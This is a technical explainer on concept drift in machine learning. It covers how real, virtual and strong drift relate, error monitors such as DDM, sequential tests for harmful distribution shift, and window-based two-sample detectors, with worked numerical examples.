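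None of the implications holds for an inconsistent learner. Hinder and colleagues give examples with models that predict 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Suppose the inputs −1, 0 and 1 have labels 0, 0 and 1 at first, and 0, 1 and 1 later. The best threshold moves from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, which is strong drift. But a learner that ignores its data and always returns the threshold −½ gains nothing from retraining.

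In the opposite case, the first window contains only −1 with label 0 and 0 with label 1, and the second adds 1 with label 1. Any threshold between −1 and 0 is best in both windows, so there isn't even weak drift. But suppose a learner returns the threshold ½ until it has seen the input 1, and −½ afterwards. (The paper prints these two thresholds the wrong way round.) Retraining then reduces the error on the new data from a third to zero. An improvement after retraining is therefore evidence of a change in the best model only if the learner found a best model for the first window.

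### When real drift and strong drift are the same

Hinder and colleagues prove that real drift and strong model drift coincide for sufficiently flexible classifiers under squared loss. In this theorem, each label y is 0 or 1, a model h assigns probability h(x) to input x having label 1, and the loss is (h(x) − y)². "Sufficiently flexible" means, roughly, that models in the class can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

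Let p_W(x) be the probability of label 1 for input x in window W. The risk then splits into two parts:

L_W(h) = E_W[(h(X) − p_W(X))²] + E_W[p_W(X)(1 − p_W(X))].

The second part comes from noise in the labels, so the choice of model doesn't affect it. A flexible class of models can make the first part as small as desired, so the excess risk is the average squared distance between h and p_W.

If there is no real drift, one function gives the correct label probabilities in every window. Virtual drift can change how often each input occurs, but a model that is right about every input remains the best one. A model close to this function is therefore near-best in every window, so there is no strong drift. If there is real drift, some inputs occur in two windows with different label probabilities. For such an input x, a single value h(x) can't be close to both, so there is strong drift. The printed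 proof has "virtual drift" where it should have "real drift".

Whether there is strong drift depends on the loss function as much as on the flexibility of the model class. When the reader becomes choosier, the probability that an article on dwelling houses is relevant falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Under squared loss, the best single forecast for both periods is 0.8, which has an excess risk of 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006 in each. There is therefore strong drift for any C below 0.006, although there is none under 0–1 loss.

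The same can happen when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose passing an irrelevant article is four times as bad for the reader as blocking a relevant one. The filter should then pass an article only if the probability that it is relevant is above 0.8. The best rule for articles about dwelling houses changes from passing to blocking, so the old filter is out of date.

### Virtual drift and limited models

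Purely virtual drift can force a model to change if the model isn't flexible enough. In Hinder and colleagues' example, each input is a point (x₁, x₂) in a square, labeled "plus" if the two coordinates have the same sign and "minus" otherwise, a pattern known as XOR. In the first window, the points are spread evenly over the left half of the square, where x₁ is negative. In the second, they are spread over the right half. The labeling rule stays the same throughout.

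The points labelled "plus" lie below the horizontal axis on the left and above it on the right. A linear classifier, which separates the labels with one straight line, can be perfect in either window, but it has to reverse its predictions between them. A classifier that predicts "plus" above its line misclassifies at least half of every vertical slice through the left half of the square, and one that predicts "plus" below its line does the same on the right. If the line is vertical, the classifier gets half of each slice wrong. Every linear classifier therefore has an excess risk of at least 0.5 in one of the windows, so this example has strong drift but no real drift.

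Cossu and colleagues call this pure expansionary virtual drift. In the mixed form, the labelling also changes in part of the original region.

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, show that such mismatches occur for every limited class of binary classifiers under 0–1 loss. They measure a class's flexibility by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers in the plane, d = 3. They define model drift by comparing the best single model for the whole stream with the best models for separate times. With two windows, it amounts to strong drift. They prove two results, both with labels free of noise:

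- On any set of more than 4(d + 1) inputs, there can be real drift without model drift.
- On some set of at most d + 1 inputs, there can be model drift without real drift, provided that the class contains more than 2^d models.

XOR illustrates the second result, since one point in each quarter of the square gives d + 1 = 4 inputs. The first result follows from counting. Each extra input doubles the number of possible labellings, so they soon outnumber the combinations of model and error count. Two different labellings must then have the same best model, with the same risk.

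With threshold models, for which d = 1, six equally common inputs can be enough for labels to change without moving the best threshold. Suppose the labels, in order, are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and later become 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Two labels have changed, but the best threshold is still between the third and fourth inputs, with one error in six both times.

### When old data may be kept

Strong drift bears directly on whether to delete old training data. Suppose that a learner combines two windows, and that a share w of the observations is old. The risk of a model on the combined data is a weighted average of its risks in the two windows. If there is no strong drift, the lowest risk on the combined data is the same weighted average of the two lowest risks, because some models approach both at once. The excess risk on the combined data is then

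w·e₁(h) + (1 − w)·e₂(h).

Neither term can be negative, so a model whose excess risk on the combined data is at most ε has an excess risk of at most ε/(1 − w) on the new data. With enough data, the old observations do no harm, but they can slow learning. For example, if 90% of the data are old, an excess risk of 0.01 on the combined data allows an excess risk of up to 0.10 on the new data.

Hinder and colleagues conclude that virtual drift alone gives no reason to clear the training window for decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and radial basis function networks, because these can approximate any labelling rule. This assumes that the models can grow as complex as necessary, since a tree with a single split would have the same difficulty with XOR as a straight line. Clearing the window may be necessary for linear regression and linear support vector machines, which separate the classes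 with a straight line or plane.

Old data can still be useful when the old model is out of date. A tree trained only on the left half of the XOR square may learn that points below the horizontal axis are "plus" and apply this everywhere, which would misclassify the whole right half. This tree is out of date, even though there is no strong drift for trees in general. A tree trained on both halves can learn the full rule, and the old data help it stay accurate if points from the left return.

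After strong drift, old data may mislead the learner, but they don't always change its choice. After the purchase of the house, a rule fitted to old and new articles together is right for the new period once more than half of them are new. Probability estimates take longer to recover. If 60% of the articles are new, the combined data give an estimated probability of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 that an article on dwelling houses is relevant, while the current probability is 0.1.

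Real drift may affect only part of the input space, and a flexible model can then keep using old examples from the rest. Cossu and colleagues associate extensive relearning and forgetting with severe real drift, which changes the labels across a large region.

Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, add that updating a model could even make it worse if the labels have become noisier but the best decision boundary has not moved, as with the choosier reader.

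### The 2022 experiments

Hinder and colleagues tested these ideas on 11 datasets, eight synthetic and three from real records of electricity prices, forest cover and weather. They shuffled the real data to remove any unknown drift. They then created real drift by switching labels, and virtual drift by dividing the input space with a random decision tree. Each dataset therefore had two input distributions and two labelling rules, in all four combinations.

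The eight learners were a decision tree, three methods that combine many trees (random forest, bagging and AdaBoost), k-nearest neighbours, naive Bayes and two linear classifiers (a perceptron and a linear support vector machine). The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times and compared every result with a baseline that had no drift between training and test data.

| Training data | After real drift | After virtual drift |
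|---|---|---|
| Old window only | Less accurate than the baseline | Less accurate than the baseline |
| Old and new windows | Better than the old window only, but less accurate than the baseline | Better than the old window only, mostly with no clear difference from the baseline |

The exceptions came from AGRAWAL, a synthetic dataset. After virtual drift, its results were inconclusive for the perceptron and the support vector machine trained only on the old window, and adding the new window did not clearly help the support vector machine. When real and virtual drift occurred together, models trained on the old window did worse than under virtual drift alone.

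Even the flexible learners lost accuracy after virtual drift when they were trained only on the old window. This is consistent with the theorem on real and strong drift, which concerns only whether one good model exists. A learner may still fail to find that model from data that cover a different region. When the learners were trained on both windows, the decision tree and nearest neighbours benefited most, the forest, bagging and AdaBoost benefited moderately, and naive Bayes, the perceptron and the support vector machine did not benefit. This order roughly matches what the theory predicts from the models' flexibility.

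The size of the losses is less informative because the researchers built the drift into the data themselves. In *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026) later developed a method for creating more realistic benchmarks while controlling both kinds of drift. According to Vaquet and Hinder, the team found that drift increased the loss only marginally on the real-world datasets. Real drift was more harmful than virtual drift on synthetic streams, but the team could not confirm this on the real-world ones.

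### Comparing an old model with a new one

A practical check based on algorithmic drift is to train a new model on recent data and see whether it beats the old one there. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) makes this comparison over a whole stream of software samples. In one scenario, a model trained on the first batch classifies all later batches. In the other, each batch has its own newly trained model. The second scenario also involves choosing new settings for the learning algorithm each time, so any advantage would come partly from better settings.

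Soriano and colleagues use a similar diagnostic for forecasting, one window at a time. They train a predictor f₀ on the initial period. For each later window w, they train a local predictor f_w on the first half and test both on the second half. They measure error by RMSE, the square root of the mean squared error, and calculate

D_w = max(0, RMSE(f₀,w)/RMSE(f₀,val) − 1)

G_w = max(0, [RMSE(f₀,w) − RMSE(f_w,w)]/RMSE(f₀,w))

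score = max(D_w·G_w, G_w),

where "val" stands for validation data from before the test period. D_w measures how much the old predictor has deteriorated, and G_w measures what share of its current error the local predictor removes. If the old predictor's error rises from 2 to 3 and the local one's is 2.4, then D_w = 0.5, G_w = 0.2 and the score is 0.2. If the old error rises to 8 instead, D_w = 3, G_w = 0.7 and the score is 2.1.

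The score is zero whenever the local predictor does no better than the old one, however much the old one has deteriorated. Deterioration affects the score only if the old predictor's error has more than doubled, because otherwise G_w is at least as large as the product.

| Dataset | Windows with strong evidence | Highest score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 6 | 18.410 | Material drift |
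| Road traffic | 7 | 1.811 | Material drift |
| Transformer temperature, ETTh1 | 1 | 0.561 | Weak or inconclusive |
| Transformer temperature, ETTm2 | 0 | 0.594 | No material drift |
| Transformer temperature, ETTm1 | 0 | 0.346 | No material drift |
| Electricity use | 0 | 0.159 | No material drift |
| Transformer temperature, ETTh2 | 0 | 0.005 | No material drift |
| Weather | 0 | 0.000 | No material drift |

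Since G_w cannot exceed 1, the highest score for exchange rates means the old predictor's error was more than 19 times its validation error. The verdicts near the middle of the table are less clear. ETTm2 has a higher maximum score than ETTh1 but a more reassuring verdict, so the verdicts cannot be based on the highest score alone.

The test can also miss changes. The local predictor is trained on only half a window, so it may perform worse than an old predictor with more training data even though the best model has changed. A score of zero, as for the weather data, therefore means that retraining on that much recent data would not have helped, but a better model than the old one may still exist. Recurring concepts also make drift harder to detect, because the old predictor becomes accurate again whenever its concept returns. Soriano and colleagues built drift into seven synthetic datasets,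 and the diagnostic gave weak or inconclusive results for the two with recurring concepts.

A high score on the diagnostic doesn't guarantee that a particular update method will help. On the exchange-rate data, Soriano and colleagues' frozen forecasting model had a mean squared error of 0.761, averaged over four forecasting distances. Updating a small part of the model at every step raised the error to 0.766, and updating that part selectively gave 0.761. The diagnostic compares separately trained predictors, while these updates changed only a small part of an existing model.

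### Sample size, cost and the size of the loss

The definitions of strong, weak and algorithmic drift require only some C greater than zero. An excess risk of 0.48 after the purchase of a house and one of 0.006 after a slight change in taste therefore both count as strong drift under their respective losses. The definitions don't specify how large a loss is worth acting on, or whether the gain would justify retraining, which a later section discusses.

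They also assume unlimited data. Suppose the probability of an event rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Under squared loss this is strong drift, because no single forecast is exactly right in both periods. After the change, a forecast based on 10,000 old observations has an expected excess risk of about 0.0004, almost all of it because the probability has moved. The expected excess risk of a forecast based on 100 new observations is about 0.0025, because a sample that small is unreliable. The outdated forecast remains better until there are about 590 new observations.

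*When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) identifies the same gap in drift detectors, which react to a change but don't indicate how much new data reliable retraining requires. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) addresses how far back a learner should look. It considers the longest run of recent periods in which each model's risk stays close to its latest value, within a tolerance that depends on the run's length. The paper proves a bound on the excess risk that depends on the length of this run, or on the longest window the algorithm considers if that is shorter. Under this criterion, slightly outdated data can still be worth using, even when the change meets the definition of strong drift.

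Finally, strong and weak drift concern the models in a class, not the deployed model in particular. A deployed model can be poor from the start and remain just as poor while the best model in the class stays the same. There is then no strong or weak drift, but replacing the deployed model would still reduce the risk.

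## Does a rising error rate show that a model is out of date?

Training a new model on every window to compare it with the old one usually takes too much computation, so many systems instead monitor the current model's test-then-train error and retrain when it rises. In a 2022 paper on decision boundaries and loss, Hinder and colleagues examined when a rise in error justifies retraining.

### Loss-based model drift

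They define a further kind of model drift, which occurs when the loss of a near-best model rises. Formally, there is loss-based model drift between windows W₁ and W₂ if there is a C > 0 such that, for every positive ε < C, some model h in the hypothesis class has

e₁(h) ≤ ε and L₂(h) > L₁(h) + C.

As before, L stands for risk and e for excess risk. Weak drift compares a model with the best one available in W₂, whereas loss-based drift compares the model with its own past. If L₁* and L₂* are the lowest risks that the class can reach or approach, then

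L₂(h) − L₁(h) = [e₂(h) − e₁(h)] + [L₂* − L₁*].

The rise in a model's risk is therefore the rise in its excess risk plus any rise in the lowest achievable risk. Retraining can remove only the rise in excess risk.

If the lowest achievable risk stays the same, any change in a model's risk is a change in its excess risk. A model trained by a consistent learner on enough data starts with an excess risk near zero, so any later rise in its risk is about equal to the reduction a new model would bring. Hinder and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the trained model has loss-based drift exactly when there is algorithmic drift, meaning that training on the new window gives a better model than training on the old one. The theorem doesn't require a unique best model.

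Weak drift implies loss-based drift as long as the lowest achievable risk has not fallen, and loss-based drift implies weak drift as long as that risk has not risen.

### Noise can mislead in both directions

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, but noise flips some share of the labels at random. The old model uses a threshold of 0.5, which was right at first.

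| Change | Old model's error before | Old model's error after | Lowest possible error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stays at 0.5, noise rises from 5% to 20% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Threshold moves to 0.6, noise stays at 20% | 20% | 26% | 20% |
| Threshold moves to 0.6, noise falls from 20% to 12.5% | 20% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Threshold moves to 0.6, noise falls from 20% to 0 | 20% | 10% | 0% |

When only the noise rises, the error quadruples and retraining does not reduce it. When the threshold moves and the noise disappears, the old model's error halves, but a new model would make no errors. A monitor that reacts to falls in the error rate as well as rises would detect this change, but it would miss the case in which noise falls to 12.5%, because the drop in noise offsets the effect of the moved threshold and the error rate stays the same.

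The error rate alone doesn't show whether the labels became noisier or the threshold moved. A rise in error from 5% to 20% could also mean that the noise stayed at 5% and the threshold moved to 0.67. In that case, retraining would bring the error back to 5%.

Hinder and colleagues give small examples of both failures. In one, a threshold model misclassifies a quarter of the data in both windows (the paper gives the figure as a half), although a different threshold would classify all the data in the later window correctly.

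### The Drift Detection Method

The best-known error monitor is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). It assumes that a learner's error rate falls as more data arrive from a fixed distribution, so that a significant rise suggests drift. The procedure has five steps:

1. After observation i, calculate the model's error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
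2. Whenever p + s reaches a new low, store the two values as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s ≥ p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start to collect observations.
4. If p + s ≥ p_min + 3s_min, declare drift and train a new model on the observations since the warning.
5. If the error rate falls again before it reaches the drift level, treat the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a model's error rate reaches its minimum of 10% after 1,000 observations. Then s_min = √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) ≈ 0.0095, so the warning level is 0.119 and the drift level is 0.128. If the model's error probability jumps to 30% and errors arrive at exactly that rate, DDM issues a warning after about 50 more observations and declares drift after about 104. The new model then has only the 55 or so observations since the warning to learn from.

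DDM reacts more slowly after a long stable period, because p averages over all observations since the model's start. If the error rate had been 10% for 10,000 observations instead of 1,000, the same jump would have taken about 308 observations to trigger an alarm.

In the example with noisier labels, if 1,000 observations came before the change, DDM would declare drift about 100 observations after it. DDM would then replace a model that has the right threshold with one trained on about 50 noisy observations. When the threshold moves and the noise disappears, DDM records a new minimum and keeps the outdated model.

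The original experiments could not have revealed either problem. Gama and colleagues used eight artificial datasets, and in all of them the lowest error that a flexible learner could reach was the same before and after each drift. Seven had no noise, and the drift in the eighth only swapped its two noisy classes. In these experiments, detection reduced a neural network's final error on the STAGGER concepts from 35.1% to 0.2%, and a decision tree's from 26.5% to 1.6%. A perceptron gained little, and on three datasets its error was slightly higher with detection.

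DDM was also tested on Australian electricity prices, where nobody knows when drift occurred. On the last day of data, a decision tree had an error of 18.7% when trained on all earlier data, 12.5% when trained on the last year and 10.4% when trained on the period that DDM selected. A search over 134 training periods, which used the test labels to choose the best one, found none with a lower error. On the last week, the tree's error was 19.9% with the period DDM selected and 19.0% with the best period.

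### Other error monitors

Many later methods change what DDM measures or how it sets its thresholds. Bayram and colleagues describe the following:

| Method | Main difference from DDM |
|---|---|
| EDDM | Tracks the distance between successive errors |
| RDDM | Regularly drops old observations from long stable periods |
| HDDM | Tests moving averages with Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that requires no normal approximation |
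| FHDDM | Compares recent accuracy in a sliding window with the highest accuracy so far |
| ECDD | Gives recent errors more weight |
| DDM-OCI | Tracks recall for the rarer class, the share of its members that the model finds |
| Linear Four Rates | Tracks true and false positive and negative rates |

EDDM aims to detect gradual drift earlier. According to the documentation page *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM* from scikit-multiflow, a Python library for data streams, EDDM stores the running average and standard deviation of the distance between errors, and the maximum of each. A model with a 10% error rate makes an error every ten observations on average, and this distance shrinks as the model gets worse.

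DDM-OCI is meant for rare classes, whose errors barely affect the overall error rate. Suppose that 1% of transactions are fraudulent and a model's recall for fraud falls from 80% to 40%. Missed frauds then rise only from 0.2% to 0.6% of all transactions, although the model finds half as many frauds as before. Bayram and colleagues report that DDM-OCI raises many false alarms when drift affects the majority class. They say that Linear Four Rates improves on it by monitoring all four rates.

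Other monitors, such as ADWIN, compare errors in different time windows. All of these methods measure the current model's performance, so they cannot show how well a new model would do.

### A different standard: harmful shift

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposes an alarm for organisations that only want to know whether a model is still good enough. It defines a shift as harmful if it raises the model's risk above its original level by more than a tolerance ε, which the user chooses, and as benign otherwise. In the noise examples, with a tolerance of five percentage points, the rise in noise from 5% to 20% is harmful even though retraining wouldn't help, while the shift that halves the old model's error is benign even though the model is out of date.

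The distribution may keep changing after deployment, so Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the running risk, the average of the model's risks at all times so far:

R̄_t = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_t)/t.

Let R₀ be the original risk. The test should raise an alarm if R̄_t > R₀ + ε at some time t, and should rarely do so otherwise.

An ordinary statistical test controls false alarms only if the user decides in advance when to check. Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrated this with simulated sequences of zeros and ones whose true mean was 0.6. They calculated a common lower bound for the mean, which should exceed the true mean at most 10% of the time. The bound met this limit when they checked once at a fixed sample size. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of sequences in which it had exceeded the true mean at least once soon rose above 10%. DDM has a similar weakness. It checks after every observation,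 but the 95% and 99% confidence that Gama and colleagues associate with its warning and drift levels apply to a single check.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error probability δ among the checks, for example by giving check i a share of 6δ/(π²i²). These shares add up to δ, but the test becomes slow to detect real changes because it treats overlapping checks as if they were unrelated.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. The test has three parts:

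- A labelled sample from before deployment gives an upper bound U on the original risk, which fails with probability at most δ_S.
- The labels that arrive after deployment give a lower bound L_t on the running risk. The probability that this bound ever fails is at most δ_T.
- The test raises an alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε.

If no harmful shift has occurred and both bounds are correct, then L_t ≤ R̄_t ≤ R₀ + ε ≤ U + ε at every time, so the alarm doesn't go off. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to fail, which has probability at most δ_S + δ_T however often anyone checks. The proof requires independent observations and a loss with known limits, but it doesn't restrict how the distribution changes.

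With 1,000 observations from before deployment, Podkopaev and Ramdas obtained an upper bound U about 0.025 above the measured risk. If the measured error is 10% and the tolerance is five percentage points, U is about 12.5%, and the alarm goes off only when the lower bound on the error after deployment exceeds about 17.5%.

They also tested a neural network trained to recognise clean images of handwritten digits. With a tolerance of ten points, several distortions of the images were benign. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, though to a human eye it is arguably the mildest distortion. A test for any change in P(X) could not have separated the harmful distortions from the benign ones.

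### Current risk and running risk

The running risk reacts slowly to a change, as does an error rate averaged over the whole stream. Suppose a model has a 10% error probability for 1,000 observations and 30% afterwards. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the running risk does not exceed 15% until 334 observations after the change, so even a monitor with access to the true risks would not raise an alarm sooner. If the change came after 10,000 observations instead, the delay would be more than 3,300 observations.

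Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, therefore test the risk at each moment. The user sets a maximum risk r, and the test treats each observation as a bet that the risk is higher. It starts with a wealth of 1 and after t observations has

M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − r)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − r)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − r)),

where z_i is the loss on observation i and λ_i is the size of the bet, which must be at least 0 and less than 1/r. Each bet may depend only on earlier losses. The test raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ.

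For example, let r = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and λ = 2 throughout. An error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8. If the model's risk is 10%, the expected factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 10 is at most 1/10. Otherwise, a gambler could stop on reaching 10 and have an expected wealth above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. If the risk is 30%, the expected factor is 1.4, and wealth growing at the typical rate triggers an alarm after about 15 observations.

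Constant betting loses wealth while the model performs well. In this example, 100 observations at a risk of 10% typically reduce the wealth so much that an alarm then takes about 79 observations instead of 15. Timans and colleagues base the bets on the average and variance of past losses, and bet nothing while that average is below r. They can also use only a recent window of losses, which speeds up the reaction but makes false alarms more likely when those losses are misleading.

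In experiments on outlier detection and satellite images, comparing the raw running average with the permitted risk led to premature alarms. The betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit but took longer to raise an alarm. On the satellite images, it had the shortest delays of the methods that guarantee such a limit.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also avoid the influence of a long history by starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then changes to an average of at least 1/δ observations until a false alarm, though a false alarm will eventually occur in a long enough stream. For a related procedure, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay is inversely related to the increase in risk, so the procedure detects more harmful shifts sooner on average.

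### When labels are late or missing

All these monitors need true labels, which may arrive weeks or years after the prediction. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method still limits false alarms when labels are late, but it cannot raise an alarm until the labels that justify it arrive. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait a "blind period" and lists proxies that organisations can monitor in the meantime, including changes in the inputs or in the model's scores, the model's uncertainty, disagreement between models, and signals from business operations.

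A common proxy in finance is the population stability index, which adds up (q − p) × ln(q/p) over all categories, where p is a category's old share and q is its new share. Many firms treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. In the news filter example, the housing crisis raises the share of articles on dwelling houses from 0.6 to 0.8, which gives an index of 0.196, although the filter works as well as before. When the reader buys a house, the filter's error rises from 10% to 90%, but the index is 0.

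Other methods estimate performance from the model's own confidence. If a model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.9, the estimated chance of error is 0.1, and the average of these chances over all predictions is the estimated error rate. This requires calibration, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Under pure virtual drift, the estimate remains correct if the probabilities are right for every input, but a new mix of inputs can distort it if they are right only on average. Real drift usually destroys calibration, and Solozobov warns that the estimate then typically overstates the model's performance. After the purchase of the house, a filter with the old probabilities would still have an estimated error of 10%.

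Some recent methods replace calibration with a weaker assumption. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a separate model to estimate the deployed model's errors. The estimates may be inaccurate as long as they separate the largest errors from the smallest. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use the model's uncertainty for the same purpose, including for models that adapt themselves to unlabelled inputs. Under 0–1 loss, their method relies on the identity

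P(error) = P(uncertain) − P(uncertain but correct) + P(confident but wrong).

Without labels, we can measure only P(uncertain) after deployment. Schirmer and colleagues assume that P(uncertain but correct) exceeds its pre-deployment value by no more than P(confident but wrong), on average over time. The error rate is then at least the current P(uncertain) minus the old P(uncertain but correct). If 30% of the model's predictions are now uncertain, and 5% were uncertain but correct before deployment, its error rate is at least 25%.

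The assumption protects against false alarms but not against missed ones. If new inputs make the model uncertain while its predictions stay correct, the assumption fails and the test may raise a false alarm. If the model becomes confidently wrong, the assumption holds more easily, but the bound may be far too low to trigger an alarm.

### Why inputs cannot reveal pure real drift

Pure real drift leaves P(X) unchanged, so a sequence of independent inputs has the same distribution whether or not the drift has occurred. A detector that uses only these inputs is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm in both cases. If it has a 5% chance of a false alarm over some period without drift, it also has a 5% chance of an alarm over an equally long period with pure real drift.

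The same holds for scores, uncertainty and disagreement between fixed models, because they depend only on the inputs. More unlabelled data or a more sensitive test would not help. Detecting this kind of drift requires information that depends on the labels, such as customer complaints or a sample of true outcomes.

Solozobov's experiment is consistent with this argument. He injected different kinds of drift into a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of proxies detected the drift whenever P(X) changed, whether or not P(Y|X) also changed, but missed the drift that left P(X) unchanged.

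### Using a few true labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to streams with few true labels. Another model provides artificial labels for all the data, and the true labels correct its bias. In the simplest version, the estimated risk is

loss on unlabelled data, using artificial labels + loss on labelled data, using true labels − loss on labelled data, using artificial labels.

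Suppose these three losses are 0.12, 0.20 and 0.15. The artificial labels understate the loss on the labelled data by 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, so the estimate is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. This estimate is correct on average however poor the artificial labels are, because their expected contributions cancel out. Better artificial labels reduce its variance and allow earlier alarms. But the method requires the labelled and unlabelled data at each step to come from the same distribution. Labels from fraud victims who complain quickly would violate this condition, because they over-represent fraud.

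Zhang and colleagues used one true label and 15 unlabelled observations per step, and permitted a false-alarm probability of 25%.

| Task | Risk exceeds the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with artificial labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Harder questions for a language model | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

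An unsupervised test raised no alarm on the images during the experiment. The artificial labels shortened the delay by about a fifth on the images and an eighth on the questions.

*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) uses true labels to train a second model, the "inspector". Its system, CDSeer, groups recent inputs into clusters, and experts label a sample from them, at most about 1% of the data. CDSeer spreads these labels to similar inputs and trains the inspector on the result. A detector such as DDM then monitors how often the deployed model's predictions differ from the inspector's. On a dataset from the telecommunications company Ericsson, CDSeer achieved 57.1% higher precision than an earlier method that also used partial labels, with 99% fewer labels.

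CDSeer can detect pure real drift because the experts' labels reflect the current P(Y|X). But it depends on similar inputs having similar labels and on the inspector being accurate. More disagreement between the inspector and the deployed model could mean that the deployed model is out of date, or that the inspector has learned from an unrepresentative sample.

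## How are time windows compared to detect drift?

A detector can compare the data from different periods directly, without a deployed model. It needs no labels to find changes in P(X). To find changes in P(X,Y), it can treat the label as one more feature. An error monitor, by contrast, needs labels and can find only drift that changes the error of one particular model.

### The four stages

In their survey, Hinder and colleagues divide the work of such a detector into four stages:

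1. Choose one or two time windows.
2. Describe the data in them, for example with a histogram.
3. Compute how much the descriptions differ.
4. Convert the difference to a scale with a known meaning, such as a p-value, and decide whether to raise an alarm.

Suppose the camera at the crossroads recorded 20 lorries among 100 vehicles and then 34 among the next 100. Each group of 100 is a window, described by its share of lorries, and the two shares differ by 0.14. For the fourth stage, the detector can pool all 200 vehicles and randomly divide them into two groups of 100 many times. About 4% of these divisions give a difference of 0.14 or more, so the p-value is about 0.04. The detector would raise an alarm if its threshold were 0.05, but not if it were 0.01.

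### Reference windows

Most detectors compare a current window, which holds the latest observations, with a reference window. If the current window runs from t to t + l, the usual reference windows are these, in the notation of Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*:

- **Fixed:** [0, a], the same initial period each time.
- **Growing:** [0, t], everything before the current window.
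- **Sliding:** [t − l, t], the period just before the current window.

A thermometer gives the readings 20, 21, 20, 21, 20, 21, 24, 25, 24, 25, 24, 25. The current window holds the two most recent readings, and the fixed reference window holds the first four. The table shows the difference between the means of the two windows.

| Reference window | After reading 6 | After reading 8 | After reading 10 | After reading 12 |
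|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Growing | 0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Sliding | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

After a change, a fixed reference window differs from the recent window until somebody resets it. A growing reference window gradually fills with readings from the new concept, so the difference fades. With a sliding reference window, the difference disappears as soon as both windows lie after the change, and a detector that has not raised an alarm by then will miss it.

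Detectors also differ in whether they move the windows after every observation or only after a whole batch. *The Window Dilemma* points out that detectors react quickly with small windows but give more stable results with large ones, and that most leave the window size to the user.

A trained model can replace a stored reference window. For example, a model that has learned from the first four readings to predict 20.5 has an average error of 0.5 degrees before the change and 4 degrees after it. Common choices for more complex data are autoencoders, which compress and then reconstruct an observation, and models that score how unusual an observation is. A rise in the average reconstruction error or score suggests drift.

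However, the model retains only part of the information in the data. If the thermometer had instead started reading 20 every time, the error would have stayed at 0.5. Hinder and colleagues advise against this approach for monitoring because drift may not change the model's loss.

### Testing one feature at a time

Two-sample tests check whether two samples come from the same distribution. A classic example is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares two sets of numbers. For each set it computes F(x), the share of values that are at most x, and then finds the largest gap between the two curves:

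D = max_x |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|.

Suppose the old window contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the new window contains 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. At x = 2, the share of values at or below x is 0.5 in the old window and 0 in the new one. No other gap is larger, so D = 0.5.

For continuous data without drift, the distribution of D depends only on the sample sizes. With large windows of n₀ and n₁ observations, the p-value is approximately

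p ≈ 2 exp(−2D² n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁)).

With 100 observations in each window, D must reach about 0.19 for a p-value of 0.05. In the example with four values in each window, D is 0.5, but an exact calculation gives a p-value of 0.77, so this difference is no evidence of drift.

Hinder and colleagues give pseudocode for a detector based on this test. Observations that leave the current window enter a longer reference window, from which the detector draws a random sample as large as the current window. It tests each of the d features separately and raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is below the chosen threshold divided by d. Without this division, false alarms would become more likely as the number of features grows.

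Testing each feature separately cannot detect a change that affects only the correlation between features. Suppose the temperature and pressure in a boiler are each high half of the time. At first they are high together and low together, but after a valve fails, one is high whenever the other is low. Each feature keeps its distribution, so the gap between windows is zero for both features, apart from sampling error. In Hinder and colleagues' experiments on two artificial datasets where only the correlation changed, the KS detector did little better than chance.

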